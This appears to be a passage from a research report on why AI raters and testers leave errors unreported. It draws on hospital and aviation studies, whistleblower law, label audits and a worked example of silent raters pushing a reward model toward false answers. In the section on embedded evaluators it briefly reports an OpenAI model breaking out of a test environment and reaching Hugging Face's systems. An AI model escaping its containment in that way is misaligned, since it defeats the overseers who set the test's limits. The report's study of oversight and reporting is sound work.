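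People may also learn that reporting is dangerous. Labenz lost his place on the red team, and other testers could conclude that they should report problems only to the staff who run the programme. That would produce defensive silence towards the board, though testers might still report individual bad answers as before. A developer that counted only the number of reports would miss the change.

### Whose reports become public

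These incidents are known because somebody eventually spoke in public. Labenz published his story, Jones posted his letter, and OpenAI explained an update that its users had already complained about. A tester who noticed the same things and said nothing would have left no comparable record, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often testers stay silent.

Labenz's red team had about 30 members, but he describes only contacting the board himself. The others may have shared his concern but kept quiet, raised it with staff, or thought the model was safe enough.

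Successful reports are also missing from the public record. If a tester reports a dangerous answer and an engineer fixes it within days, neither has much reason to publicize it. Public incidents therefore over-represent disputes and are weak evidence of how well a company handles routine reports.

The people who speak out may also be more financially secure. Labenz had his own company and took no pay from OpenAI, and Jones was a senior engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A rater who earns $15 an hour would lose much less money, but may be unable to go a month without pay.

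### Channels for outside testers

Software companies have long received reports of security holes from outsiders, and several proposals adapt their methods of handling these reports to AI. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and many co-authors proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes at the companies that make them, and a shared system for passing a report to every company affected.

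A standard flaw report names the system and its version, describes the flaw, and explains how to reproduce it. Jones could easily report his finding this way, giving the prompt "car accident", the version of the tool, the number of attempts and the share of images that contained a sexualised woman. If the fault came from DALL-E 3, a shared reporting system would send the same report to OpenAI and other companies that used the model.

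A disclosure programme gives testers a place to send such reports and, ideally, a deadline by which the company will answer. A safe harbour is a company's promise that it will not sue outside testers or close their accounts if they act in good faith. Testers need this protection because asking a chatbot how to make a weapon, even to check whether it will answer, may break its terms of use. Labenz already had permission to test GPT-4 but, in OpenAI's view, not to talk about it, so a safe harbour would have helped him only if it covered conversations with other experts or the board.

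Some evidence suggests that people will use these channels. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, 495 people took part in a contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel that included the model's developers judged their reports and paid for those that showed the model's documentation needed correcting. In 2023, researchers made ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a period borrowed from software security.

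Both examples involved people who had set out to find flaws and could expect money or a publication, so they don't show that a reporting channel would get paid raters to report errors they now keep to themselves. A standard form also suits problems that a tester can reproduce. It would have been little help to the GPT-4o testers, who could not yet say what was wrong, or to Labenz, who had a question about the conditions for a release.

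Another proposal, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), would place independent evaluators inside AI companies and give them much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. They would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and have a clear route for escalating urgent concerns. The heads of several leading AI companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments.

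An evaluator with these terms could ask how a company decides on releases and tell the public if the company would not answer. Labenz could do neither without risking his place. The terms would also have to protect evaluators from removal, because a company that can end the arrangement at will could remove an embedded evaluator as OpenAI removed Labenz.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release, when some of the risks have already arisen. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has taken steps to become an embedded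 evaluator, so it has an interest in promoting this kind of evaluation, but the point about timing holds whoever does the work.

### What the law protects in December 2026

Legal protection matters most when someone reports outside the rating form, to a regulator, a board or the press. The main laws and proposals differ in whom they cover and what a person may report.

| Law | Are contractors covered? | Does an ordinary model error qualify? |
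|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | Employees of contracting firms are, but independent contractors are not | Only as part of a joint complaint about working conditions |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Yes | Only if it reveals a breach of the law |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, in the version attached to the defence bill | Only if it reveals a substantial and specific danger or a breach of the law |

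The National Labor Relations Act, under which the Appen raters brought their charge, protects joint complaints by the staff of an outsourcing firm, but not an expert who works through a platform as a genuinely independent contractor. Raters who jointly complain that a two-minute limit makes them approve false answers are complaining about a working condition, so they are in a stronger position than raters who only tell the press that the chatbot is bad. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

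California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most advanced models. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Mercor contractors, unpaid outside red-teamers like Labenz, and most employees who rate answers would not qualify.

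SB 53 protects reports of violations of its own rules and of dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The images that Jones found would fall far short of that threshold. The law could still reduce acquiescent silence, because it requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company and to tell them every month how the investigation is going.

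Congress could still override the law. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules would depend on the final wording.

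The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and subcontractors, so raters at an outsourcing firm can qualify, and an unpaid red-teamer might. Under the AI Act's timetable, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of that act since August 2026. It protects people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true.

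A false date in a chatbot's answer does not breach any duty under the AI Act. A rater who learned that a developer was hiding serious incidents it had to report to the authorities would have a much better claim to protection. The directive works through member states' national laws, and a rater in Kenya or the United States working on a product sold in Europe may find it hard to rely on them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger because it covers contractors as well as employees. Both versions would protect people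 who report internally or externally, and would bar employers from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

The federal whistleblower standard would suit raters much better than the other American one. A rater who finds that a chatbot regularly recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug could argue that the danger is substantial and specific, and would not have to show that it might kill more than 50 people in one incident. A single answer with a wrong dose would probably not meet the federal standard, and a false date certainly would not.

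Even a rater who qualified would have to show that the report was connected to what happened next. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A contractor would often lack even a dismissal letter as evidence, since a platform can stop offering tasks and say the project has ended.

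## Unreported errors in hospitals and cockpits

Researchers have studied unreported errors in hospitals and airlines for decades, sometimes using a separate record of what went wrong. A patient's chart can show an infection that no nurse reported, and a cockpit recorder can show whether anyone warned the captain. Neither record shows what people noticed, so the best-known figures combine errors that people noticed but didn't report, errors they missed, and events they didn't consider errors.

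### Harm in the charts and harm in the reports

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, compared harm recorded in patients' charts with the incidents that hospital staff had reported. Inspectors took a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people. Coders and nurses screened the records for possible harm, and doctors then reviewed 420 cases. The doctors found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, ranging from harm that needed brief treatment to death.

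The inspectors described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system. They answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Staff probably did not think of most of the unreported 86% of events as reportable. Hospital administrators said this was true of 62% of all events, because staff had seen no obvious error, had expected the harm as a side effect, or had considered it too minor or too common to report. In some cases, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. Some of the harm involved no error, since even a correctly chosen drug can cause bleeding.

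The other unreported events, about a quarter of all events, were of kinds that staff commonly reported. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed that a colleague would file the report. These events are the study's closest match to errors that staff noticed but didn't report, though some may have gone unnoticed. Reporting all of them would have raised the share of events captured from 14% to 38%.

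The explanations also came from administrators two years after the events, not from the nurses and doctors involved. The report does not list fear among the reasons, but administrators might be more willing to say that staff misunderstood a definition than that staff were afraid.

Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events related to catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and staff know they should report it, whereas an infection develops over days. Administrators worried that this uneven reporting steers safety work towards falls and away from problems like blood clots. Work on model errors could be skewed in the same way if raters report misspelt numbers, which Beck and colleagues' participants caught easily, but not answers that break an obscure rule.

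Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed a policy or practice after only five. They may have been right to make no changes after the others, since one report does not prove that a procedure is faulty. But staff who hear nothing back cannot tell whether the hospital considered their report and decided against a change or ignored it.

In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), Sue Evans and colleagues asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals what they considered barriers to reporting. The barrier they identified most often was lack of feedback (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). Only 43% of doctors knew how to find a report form, compared with 88% of nurses. The survey doesn't show how many more reports staff would file if hospitals removed these barriers.

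### A wider count in 2025

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. In July 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reported that hospitals missed about half of harm events, compared with 86% in the earlier exercise. The two figures measure different things, though TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* describes the change as an improvement.

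The first study counted only events that incident reporting systems had captured, while the second also counted events found in other ways. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%. They found 54% of the 94 through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring, such as automatic alerts. If no event was counted under two methods, staff reports could account for at most 6%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it.

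It was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events, understandably, since they answered the questions in 2023, five years later. If they had captured all of these, the total would be 51%.

Definitions were still the main problem. TechTarget reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals said their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events, about ten. In 2012 the inspectors had recommended a list of potentially reportable events, and both federal agencies responsible had agreed, but thirteen years later the inspectors were still asking for common definitions.

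Hospitals also failed to pass on harm they knew about. They should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities but reported only five. Someone at the hospital had recorded these events, so they had not gone unnoticed, though staff may not have known the reporting rules. A data firm could similarly receive a rater's report and not tell the developer, particularly if the report concerned the firm's own work.

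Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls in which residents suffered a major injury and went to hospital, according to a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Such falls are hard to overlook, but Medicare publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury, so a home that reports them all looks worse than one that doesn't.

### Better-led teams with more errors

Amy Edmondson found error counts hard to interpret when she studied eight hospital nursing teams for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Medical investigators gathered data on drug errors from staff reports and patients' charts over six months, while Edmondson surveyed the teams about their leadership and how well they worked together. She expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes, but they had higher error rates.

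Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about errors. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the teams and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates. In the more open teams, nurses discussed mistakes with their manager, while in others they expected blame and kept mistakes to themselves.

With only eight teams, one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably. The better-led teams might also have had sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more chances to make errors. But the study shows that we can't rank teams by their number of reported errors unless we also know how willing each team is to report them.

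Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first ward files 16 reports and the second files eight. A manager who rewards the ward with fewer reports rewards the one that made twice as many errors, and gives the first ward a reason to report less. If reports from the second ward later rise from eight to 20, its staff may be making more errors or reporting a larger share of them. Ten of the 34 administrators interviewed by HHS OIG said data from their reporting systems were hard to interpret for reasons like these.

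An independent count of errors can show whether a rise in reports comes from more errors or more reporting. If a chart review finds 40 errors in each period, a rise from eight reports to 20 means that the ward went from reporting a fifth of its errors to reporting half. Gold questions can give an AI developer a similar count.

### Airline crew who noticed and kept quiet

The hospital studies have an independent record but don't show what staff noticed. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) relies on crew members' own accounts, with no independent record to check them against. Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline about times when they could have spoken up about safety, and the crew members said they had stayed silent in half of these episodes.

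An aviation blog post, *Speaking Up?* (2017), reproduces the results by rank. Participants rated how often they had spoken up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and gave one or more reasons for staying silent in one situation they remembered.

| Rank | People | Average rating for speaking up | Most common reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | Fear of damaging relationships (53%) |
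| First officer | 334 | 31 | Fear of damaging relationships (43%) |
| Purser (head of cabin crew) | 307 | 28 | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | Fear of punishment (81%) |

Captains spoke up most, as expected of the people in charge. But pursers spoke up only half as often as the flight attendants below them, so silence did not simply increase at lower ranks. Pursers were also more likely than flight attendants to mention time pressure (41% against 13%). They may have been weighing a delay to the whole flight against a concern that might prove unfounded.

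A third of first officers and half of flight attendants said they had thought speaking up would be futile, but no captain said this. Even captains sometimes kept quiet to spare others, for example to avoid embarrassing a first officer. Age, sex and length of service made no detectable difference.

These figures come closer to measuring silence as the rest of the literature defines it, because participants recalled concerns they had actually had. But the answers depend on memory and honesty. People may remember the times they regretted keeping quiet better than the routine occasions when they spoke up, or may describe their silence as fear when they had been unsure. All participants also worked for the same airline.

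People may be unable to explain their silence even soon after the event. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident in icing conditions in which the first officer remained worried but did not repeat her call to abandon the landing. She told investigators that "she did not know why she did not say anything". The captain had almost 14,000 flight hours to her 2,109, and colleagues called him a "guru". Investigators attributed her silence to this difference in authority, an explanation she had not given.

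Sometimes people who seem to have kept quiet about an error lacked the information to recognize it. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland jet shut down the wrong engine and crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. HuffPost notes that cabin crew and passengers had seen flames coming from the other engine but did not tell the pilots. They knew an engine was on fire, but they may not have known that the pilots had shut down the working one.

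### What cockpit recordings add

Recordings show what people said without relying on their memory. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation among pilots and flight engineers and marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard. They also checked the next three turns to see whether others acted on the warning, agreed with it, rejected it or ignored it.

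Someone in the crew raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and in one of those two a bomb had destroyed the plane. Silence therefore seems much rarer in these cockpits than in earlier research, which found that people raise about 44% of their concerns. Noort and colleagues had expected this, because someone who fears for their life has a strong reason to speak.

But a single warning puts a flight in the "spoke up" group, even if it came too late or another crew member did not mention a more important worry. On one flight the co-pilot remarked on a "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but they did not react in time. The transcripts also can't show a hazard that someone noticed and never mentioned, so the researchers did not try to count how often crew members stayed silent.

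Many warnings failed because of how others responded to them. On a cargo flight, the engineer twice pointed out that the plane was losing speed while the rest of the crew looked for a light that marked the approach to the runway, and the plane stalled. In 82 accidents, crews listened well throughout, but in 33 they repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. Junior crew members spoke up less in accidents where others listened badly.

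The researchers also compared accidents before and after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce crew resource management, training in teamwork and communication. Warnings made up a smaller share of the conversation in the later accidents. The data leaves out warnings that prevented an accident, so this decline does not show that the training made crews less willing to speak up.

Suppose that crews on 100 endangered flights give a clear warning on 50, and that these warnings save ten planes. Of the 90 that crash, 40 had a warning, or 44%. After training, crews warn on 70 of 100 such flights, and the warnings save 60 planes. Now 40 planes crash, and ten of them had a warning, or 25%. Accident recordings therefore contain fewer warnings even though crews speak up more often.

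Noort and colleagues also report that listening improved after 1981, but their statistics for this are inconsistent. With their sample, the test value they give (F = 1.685) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20, not the value below 0.001 that they state. One of the figures may be a misprint. Their statistics for the decline in warnings do not have this problem.

### Reports that go to NASA

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain. Noort and colleagues use the flight as an example of poor listening to a first officer, but the crew had also never received a warning about an earlier incident. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

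The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or condition, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
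2. Analysts read the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, it loses its protection and NASA passes it on with the name attached.
3. For other reports, analysts may phone the sender for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can act, without naming the sender.
4. NASA removes identifying details and returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report.
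5. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA describes some of the reports in a monthly newsletter.

The stamped strip is valuable because pilots who file reports get limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

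The pilot therefore gains something from reporting even if nobody fixes the hazard. This addresses both fear and effort, but it also affects what people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a personal reason to file within ten days, while one who notices a confusing runway sign does not. The database can reveal hazards but can't show how common they are. No controlled trial has measured how many accidents the system has prevented.

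American hospitals have a partial equivalent. Under a 2005 law, outside bodies called patient safety organisations collect reports from hospitals, analyse them together and send back recommendations. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had fallen short of producing learning and improvement on a national scale. One likely difference from the aviation system is that the reports come from hospitals, so a hospital cannot report an error if a nurse tells nobody there about it.

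### Training the speaker or changing the listener

Many hospitals teach staff how to challenge a colleague, hoping they will speak up. Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested this kind of teaching in a randomised trial of 71 practising anaesthetists, published in 2016. Some attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before working through simulated cases, and the others attended it afterwards. During the cases, people playing a surgeon, a fellow anaesthetist and a nurse gave them reasons to object. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up.

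With about 35 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 50% to 80% in the share who objected, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, given this result, a developer has little reason to expect much from an hour of training. In discussions afterwards, the anaesthetists often said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem, and practising assertive phrases does not reduce that uncertainty.

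A surgeon's manner made much more difference in a 2014 trial by Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues. They randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon then made a planned mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students.

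The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so discouragement may have caused much of the gap. The students had also just met the surgeon, and one friendly remark might have less effect on staff who have seen their surgeon shout at people for years. But the trial suggests that changing how supervisors behave may achieve more than giving their subordinates another course.

Nurses and doctors face a similar choice outside simulations. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes a survey in which 53% of healthcare workers who witnessed mistakes said they directly confronted the person and fully expressed their concern. The other 47% may not all have been silent, since some may have told a manager or spoken more cautiously.

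### How far raters resemble nurses and pilots

For nurses, an incident report is extra paperwork on top of caring for patients, while raters mark wrong answers as part of their main job. The 14% in the hospital study therefore can't be used to estimate how often raters mark the errors they see. It is more relevant to the separate reports that raters can make, such as escalating a task or telling a supervisor that the rating guide is wrong.

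The hospital findings about definitions probably apply to both kinds of report. Nurses had general instructions to report all harm, but they reported the kinds everyone recognised. Raters told to escalate "safety concerns" may likewise report bomb-making instructions but overlook a chatbot that discourages a user from seeing a doctor. A list of examples might help, though raters could treat anything missing from it as acceptable. In the 2012 study, administrators explained some missing reports by saying the event was not on the hospital's mandatory list.

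Hospital staff sometimes leave a report to someone else, and raters have even more reason to do so if they know that several people judge each answer. Suppose a rater working alone would report a serious problem 60% of the time. If each of three raters reports it only 20% of the time because they expect the others to, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is lower than if the developer had paid for only one rater.

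Lack of feedback may also matter more to raters than to nurses. A nurse who hears nothing about a report can often see whether the ward has changed its procedure, but raters who don't know what their work is used for can't tell whether their reports changed anything. Even a client that wants to stay anonymous could reply through the data firm.

Fear of damaging relationships is less likely to apply when a rater works alone and corrects a machine, because marking a chatbot's date as wrong embarrasses nobody. The fear is more relevant to reviewers who check other raters' work and to anyone who has to tell a supervisor that the guide is mistaken. The surgeon trial suggests that the supervisor's first reply to such a message could influence whether others send one, but the effect may not be as large in a text channel between strangers.

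Nurses and pilots have professional duties and can see who might get hurt. A rater who approves a wrong dose never meets the patient who takes it, which probably weakens the motive to report. But staff in some hospitals left 16 of the 18 most serious events unreported even though they could see the victims. The finding that crew members almost always gave warnings before crashes applies least to raters, because the crew's own lives were at stake.

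A version of the aviation reporting system for raters would need different protection. The FAA can promise not to impose the formal penalties that pilots fear, but a platform can stop offering a rater work without imposing any formal penalty. Removing names from reports might not help much if only six people worked on the project. Raters would need a protection they could check, such as guaranteed access to a minimum amount of work for three months after a report.

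Such a system might be most useful for raters' own mistakes. Suppose a rater realises on Friday that she has misread a rule and wrongly approved 40 answers since Monday. If she tells the platform, her accuracy score may fall and she may lose the project, but if she doesn't, the 40 labels stay in the data. A platform could give raters the ten days that pilots have, and let them correct their labels without affecting their scores.

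## What label audits reveal, and how silence changes a trained model

In a label audit, experts relabel a sample of an AI developer's labeled data and count the disagreements. Like the hospital chart reviews, the audit estimates how many errors got through but doesn't show which of them anyone noticed.

### Two audits of well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged those that looked improbable. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet,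 a large collection of photographs, the figure was 5.8%.

These figures are minimums, because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged as suspicious. When experts checked 1,000 of those in ImageNet, they judged 16% to be wrong, which raised the estimate for the whole collection to about 20%. An audit limited to suspicious labels can therefore miss most errors. But the higher figure depends on a broad definition of error. More than half of the 16% were photographs that showed another object besides the labelled one, and only 3.2% had a clearly better label.

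The second audit covered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject and traced them to their original source where they could. An estimated 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions had an error, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

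Many of these errors had nothing to do with raters who kept quiet. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and whoever copied them turned the end of the question into option A and lost option D. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that was not included. Some law questions did not specify which country's law applied. It is possible that nobody read these questions closely before the audit.

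### Errors in scoring guides written by experts

Audits from 2026 have found errors in experts' work too. HealthBench Professional is a medical test with 1,135 scoring criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared 985 of its clinical criteria with medical guidelines. A language model made the comparisons, and people then inspected its work. The guidelines supported 881 criteria, did not mention 67 and contradicted 28. The other nine concerned points on which the guidelines described a lack of evidence or consensus. A contradiction does not prove that the expert was wrong, since guidelines can be out of date, but a model trained on those 28 criteria would learn to contradict the guidelines.

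*JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that physicians who reviewed a Japanese version of the related HealthBench test flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original criteria, which included duplicates, unfinished sentences and contradictions. In one item, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria award seven points each for listing checks for other conditions and for lifestyle advice, but four others penalise answers that stray from the question.

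Some audits find fewer problems. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), clinicians checked 100 random questions about patients' records and found one wrong answer and three uncertain ones.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026) offers rare evidence of how individual reviewers treat a known error. Three of its 45 expert-written guides for scoring financial research contained an error. The researchers had confirmed two of these against companies' annual reports before three analysts compared the guides with automatically written ones. Two analysts named both confirmed errors. The third judged the guides by how they weighted their criteria and did not comment on the wrong values. That analyst may have missed the errors or seen them and thought the weighting mattered more.

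The people who carry out an audit also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator judged 29 image labels whose accuracy the researchers already knew, and accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones. If auditors mark a share q of labels as wrong, detect a share D of the wrong ones and reject a share F of the right ones by mistake, then

true error rate = (q − F) / (D − F)

This annotator detected 71% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the right ones, so an audit that found 10% of labels wrong would imply a true rate of about 14%. The 71% is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 wrong labels.

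Preference labels are harder to audit because two careful people can prefer different answers. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), annotators, including some of the researchers, rejudged pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset without knowing the original choices. They could also declare a tie. The paper concludes that labels biased towards length or flattery are "not uncommon", but an algorithm had picked out the most suspicious pairs, so the finding does not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

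### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many errors remain when there is no answer key. Biologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

Suppose one rater flags 40 errors in a batch, another flags 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second rater has caught half of the first rater's errors. If that rater catches half of all errors, the 30 flags represent a total of 60:

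40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different errors between them, so about ten remain.

Now suppose the batch contains another 40 errors of a kind that neither rater will report, perhaps because each takes ten unpaid minutes to document. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, although the true number is 100. The estimate would be the same whether the raters missed those 40 errors or noticed them and didn't report them.

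The estimate can be far too low even if raters report a few errors of every kind. Suppose there are 50 easy errors that each rater flags 80% of the time and 50 awkward ones that each flags 10% of the time. On average, each rater flags 45 errors, and 32.5 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 45² / 32.5, or about 62, when the true total is 100. The large overlap makes the raters look thorough, but almost all of it comes from the easy errors. False alarms raise the estimate. If each rater in the first example also flags ten correct answers, with no overlap, the estimate becomes 50 × 40 / 20, or 100.

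*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that in tests on real software inspections, the models also tended to underestimate the number of faults, most of all with fewer than four inspectors. Adding raters would help with errors that each overlooks by chance, but not with errors that all of them avoid reporting.

A bad estimate can also look like a good one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents several incomplete logs had all missed. When records went missing at random, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When actions that one log couldn't show were a fifth more likely to disappear from the others, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider.

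### What silence does to a reward model

The formula for predicting preferences at the start of this report is called the Bradley–Terry model. It can also be turned round. If a share p of raters prefer the correct answer to the wrong one, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the correct answer higher by

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a false date. If 70% see the error and choose the correct answer, while the other 30% miss it and choose the polished one, the log-odds gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the correct answer.

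If raters click the wrong button at random 20% of the time, p becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62, and the gap shrinks to +0.49. If instead half of those who saw the error keep quiet and choose the polished answer, p falls to 0.35 and the gap becomes −0.62, so the reward model scores the false answer higher even though most raters knew it was false.

Developers then train the chatbot on these scores, usually with a limit on how far it can move from where it started. In the standard formulation, training ideally multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the correct answer by e^(gap/β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. The last column below is for a chatbot that gave the correct answer 80% of the time before training, with β set at 0.2.

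| What happens to the labels | Raters' labels favouring the correct answer | Reward gap | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sees the error reports it | 70% | +0.85 | 99.6% |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 62% | +0.49 | 98% |
| 35% of labels flip at random | 56% | +0.24 | 93% |
| Half of those who see the error stay silent | 35% | −0.62 | 15% |

In each of the last two rows, 35 of every 100 labels are altered. Random mistakes partly cancel out because some turn a wrong choice into a right one, but silence moves labels only towards the wrong answer. Random flips would have to affect 50% of labels to remove the preference for the correct answer, whereas here it disappears once 29% of the raters who see the error keep quiet.

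Hiring more raters makes the wrong result look more certain. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.03 to −0.21 with 100 raters, and narrows to between −0.66 and −0.58 with 10,000. A developer who saw only the second interval would have good statistical reason to believe that people prefer the false answer.

The damage would be the same if only 35% of raters had seen the error and all of them had reported it.

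A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so if raters reliably mark down false dates elsewhere, it may still score the one in this example correctly despite the bad labels. Silence does the most harm when raters consistently fail to report one kind of error, such as a false claim that takes a long search to disprove. A rater who doesn't report the error but rates the two answers equally does less harm than one who picks the polished answer.

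Some evidence suggests that wrong preference labels make trained models worse. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in a dataset of chatbot answers and 20% in a dataset of summaries. It then compared models trained on each version of the labels with a model that had no preference training. For chatbot answers, the win rate against that model rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the reversed ones. For summaries, it rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

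This kind of repair works when most labels of a given type are right. In the silence example, 65% of the labels favour the false answer, so the reward model would learn to favour it too. The repair would then reverse the other 35%, which came from the raters who reported the error.

### Planting errors, then asking what people saw

Studies that plant errors usually count only what participants report. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), for example, 20 people reviewed an AI's plan and data analysis containing eight planted defects, and the researchers credited each person only with the defects they wrote about. Someone who noticed a defect and didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

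*Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* ("Do junior doctors and nurses voice safety concerns?"; St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues, 2012) studied anaesthesia teams in a simulator, where 41 junior doctors and 18 nurses worked with senior doctors they knew. The researchers had secretly told each senior doctor to make seven mistakes. Team members could quietly correct four of them, such as an oxygen supply left off, but could correct the other three only by speaking up. Those three were a stomach tube left in place and two drugs that could have killed the patient. The senior doctor would give way only to a clear objection.

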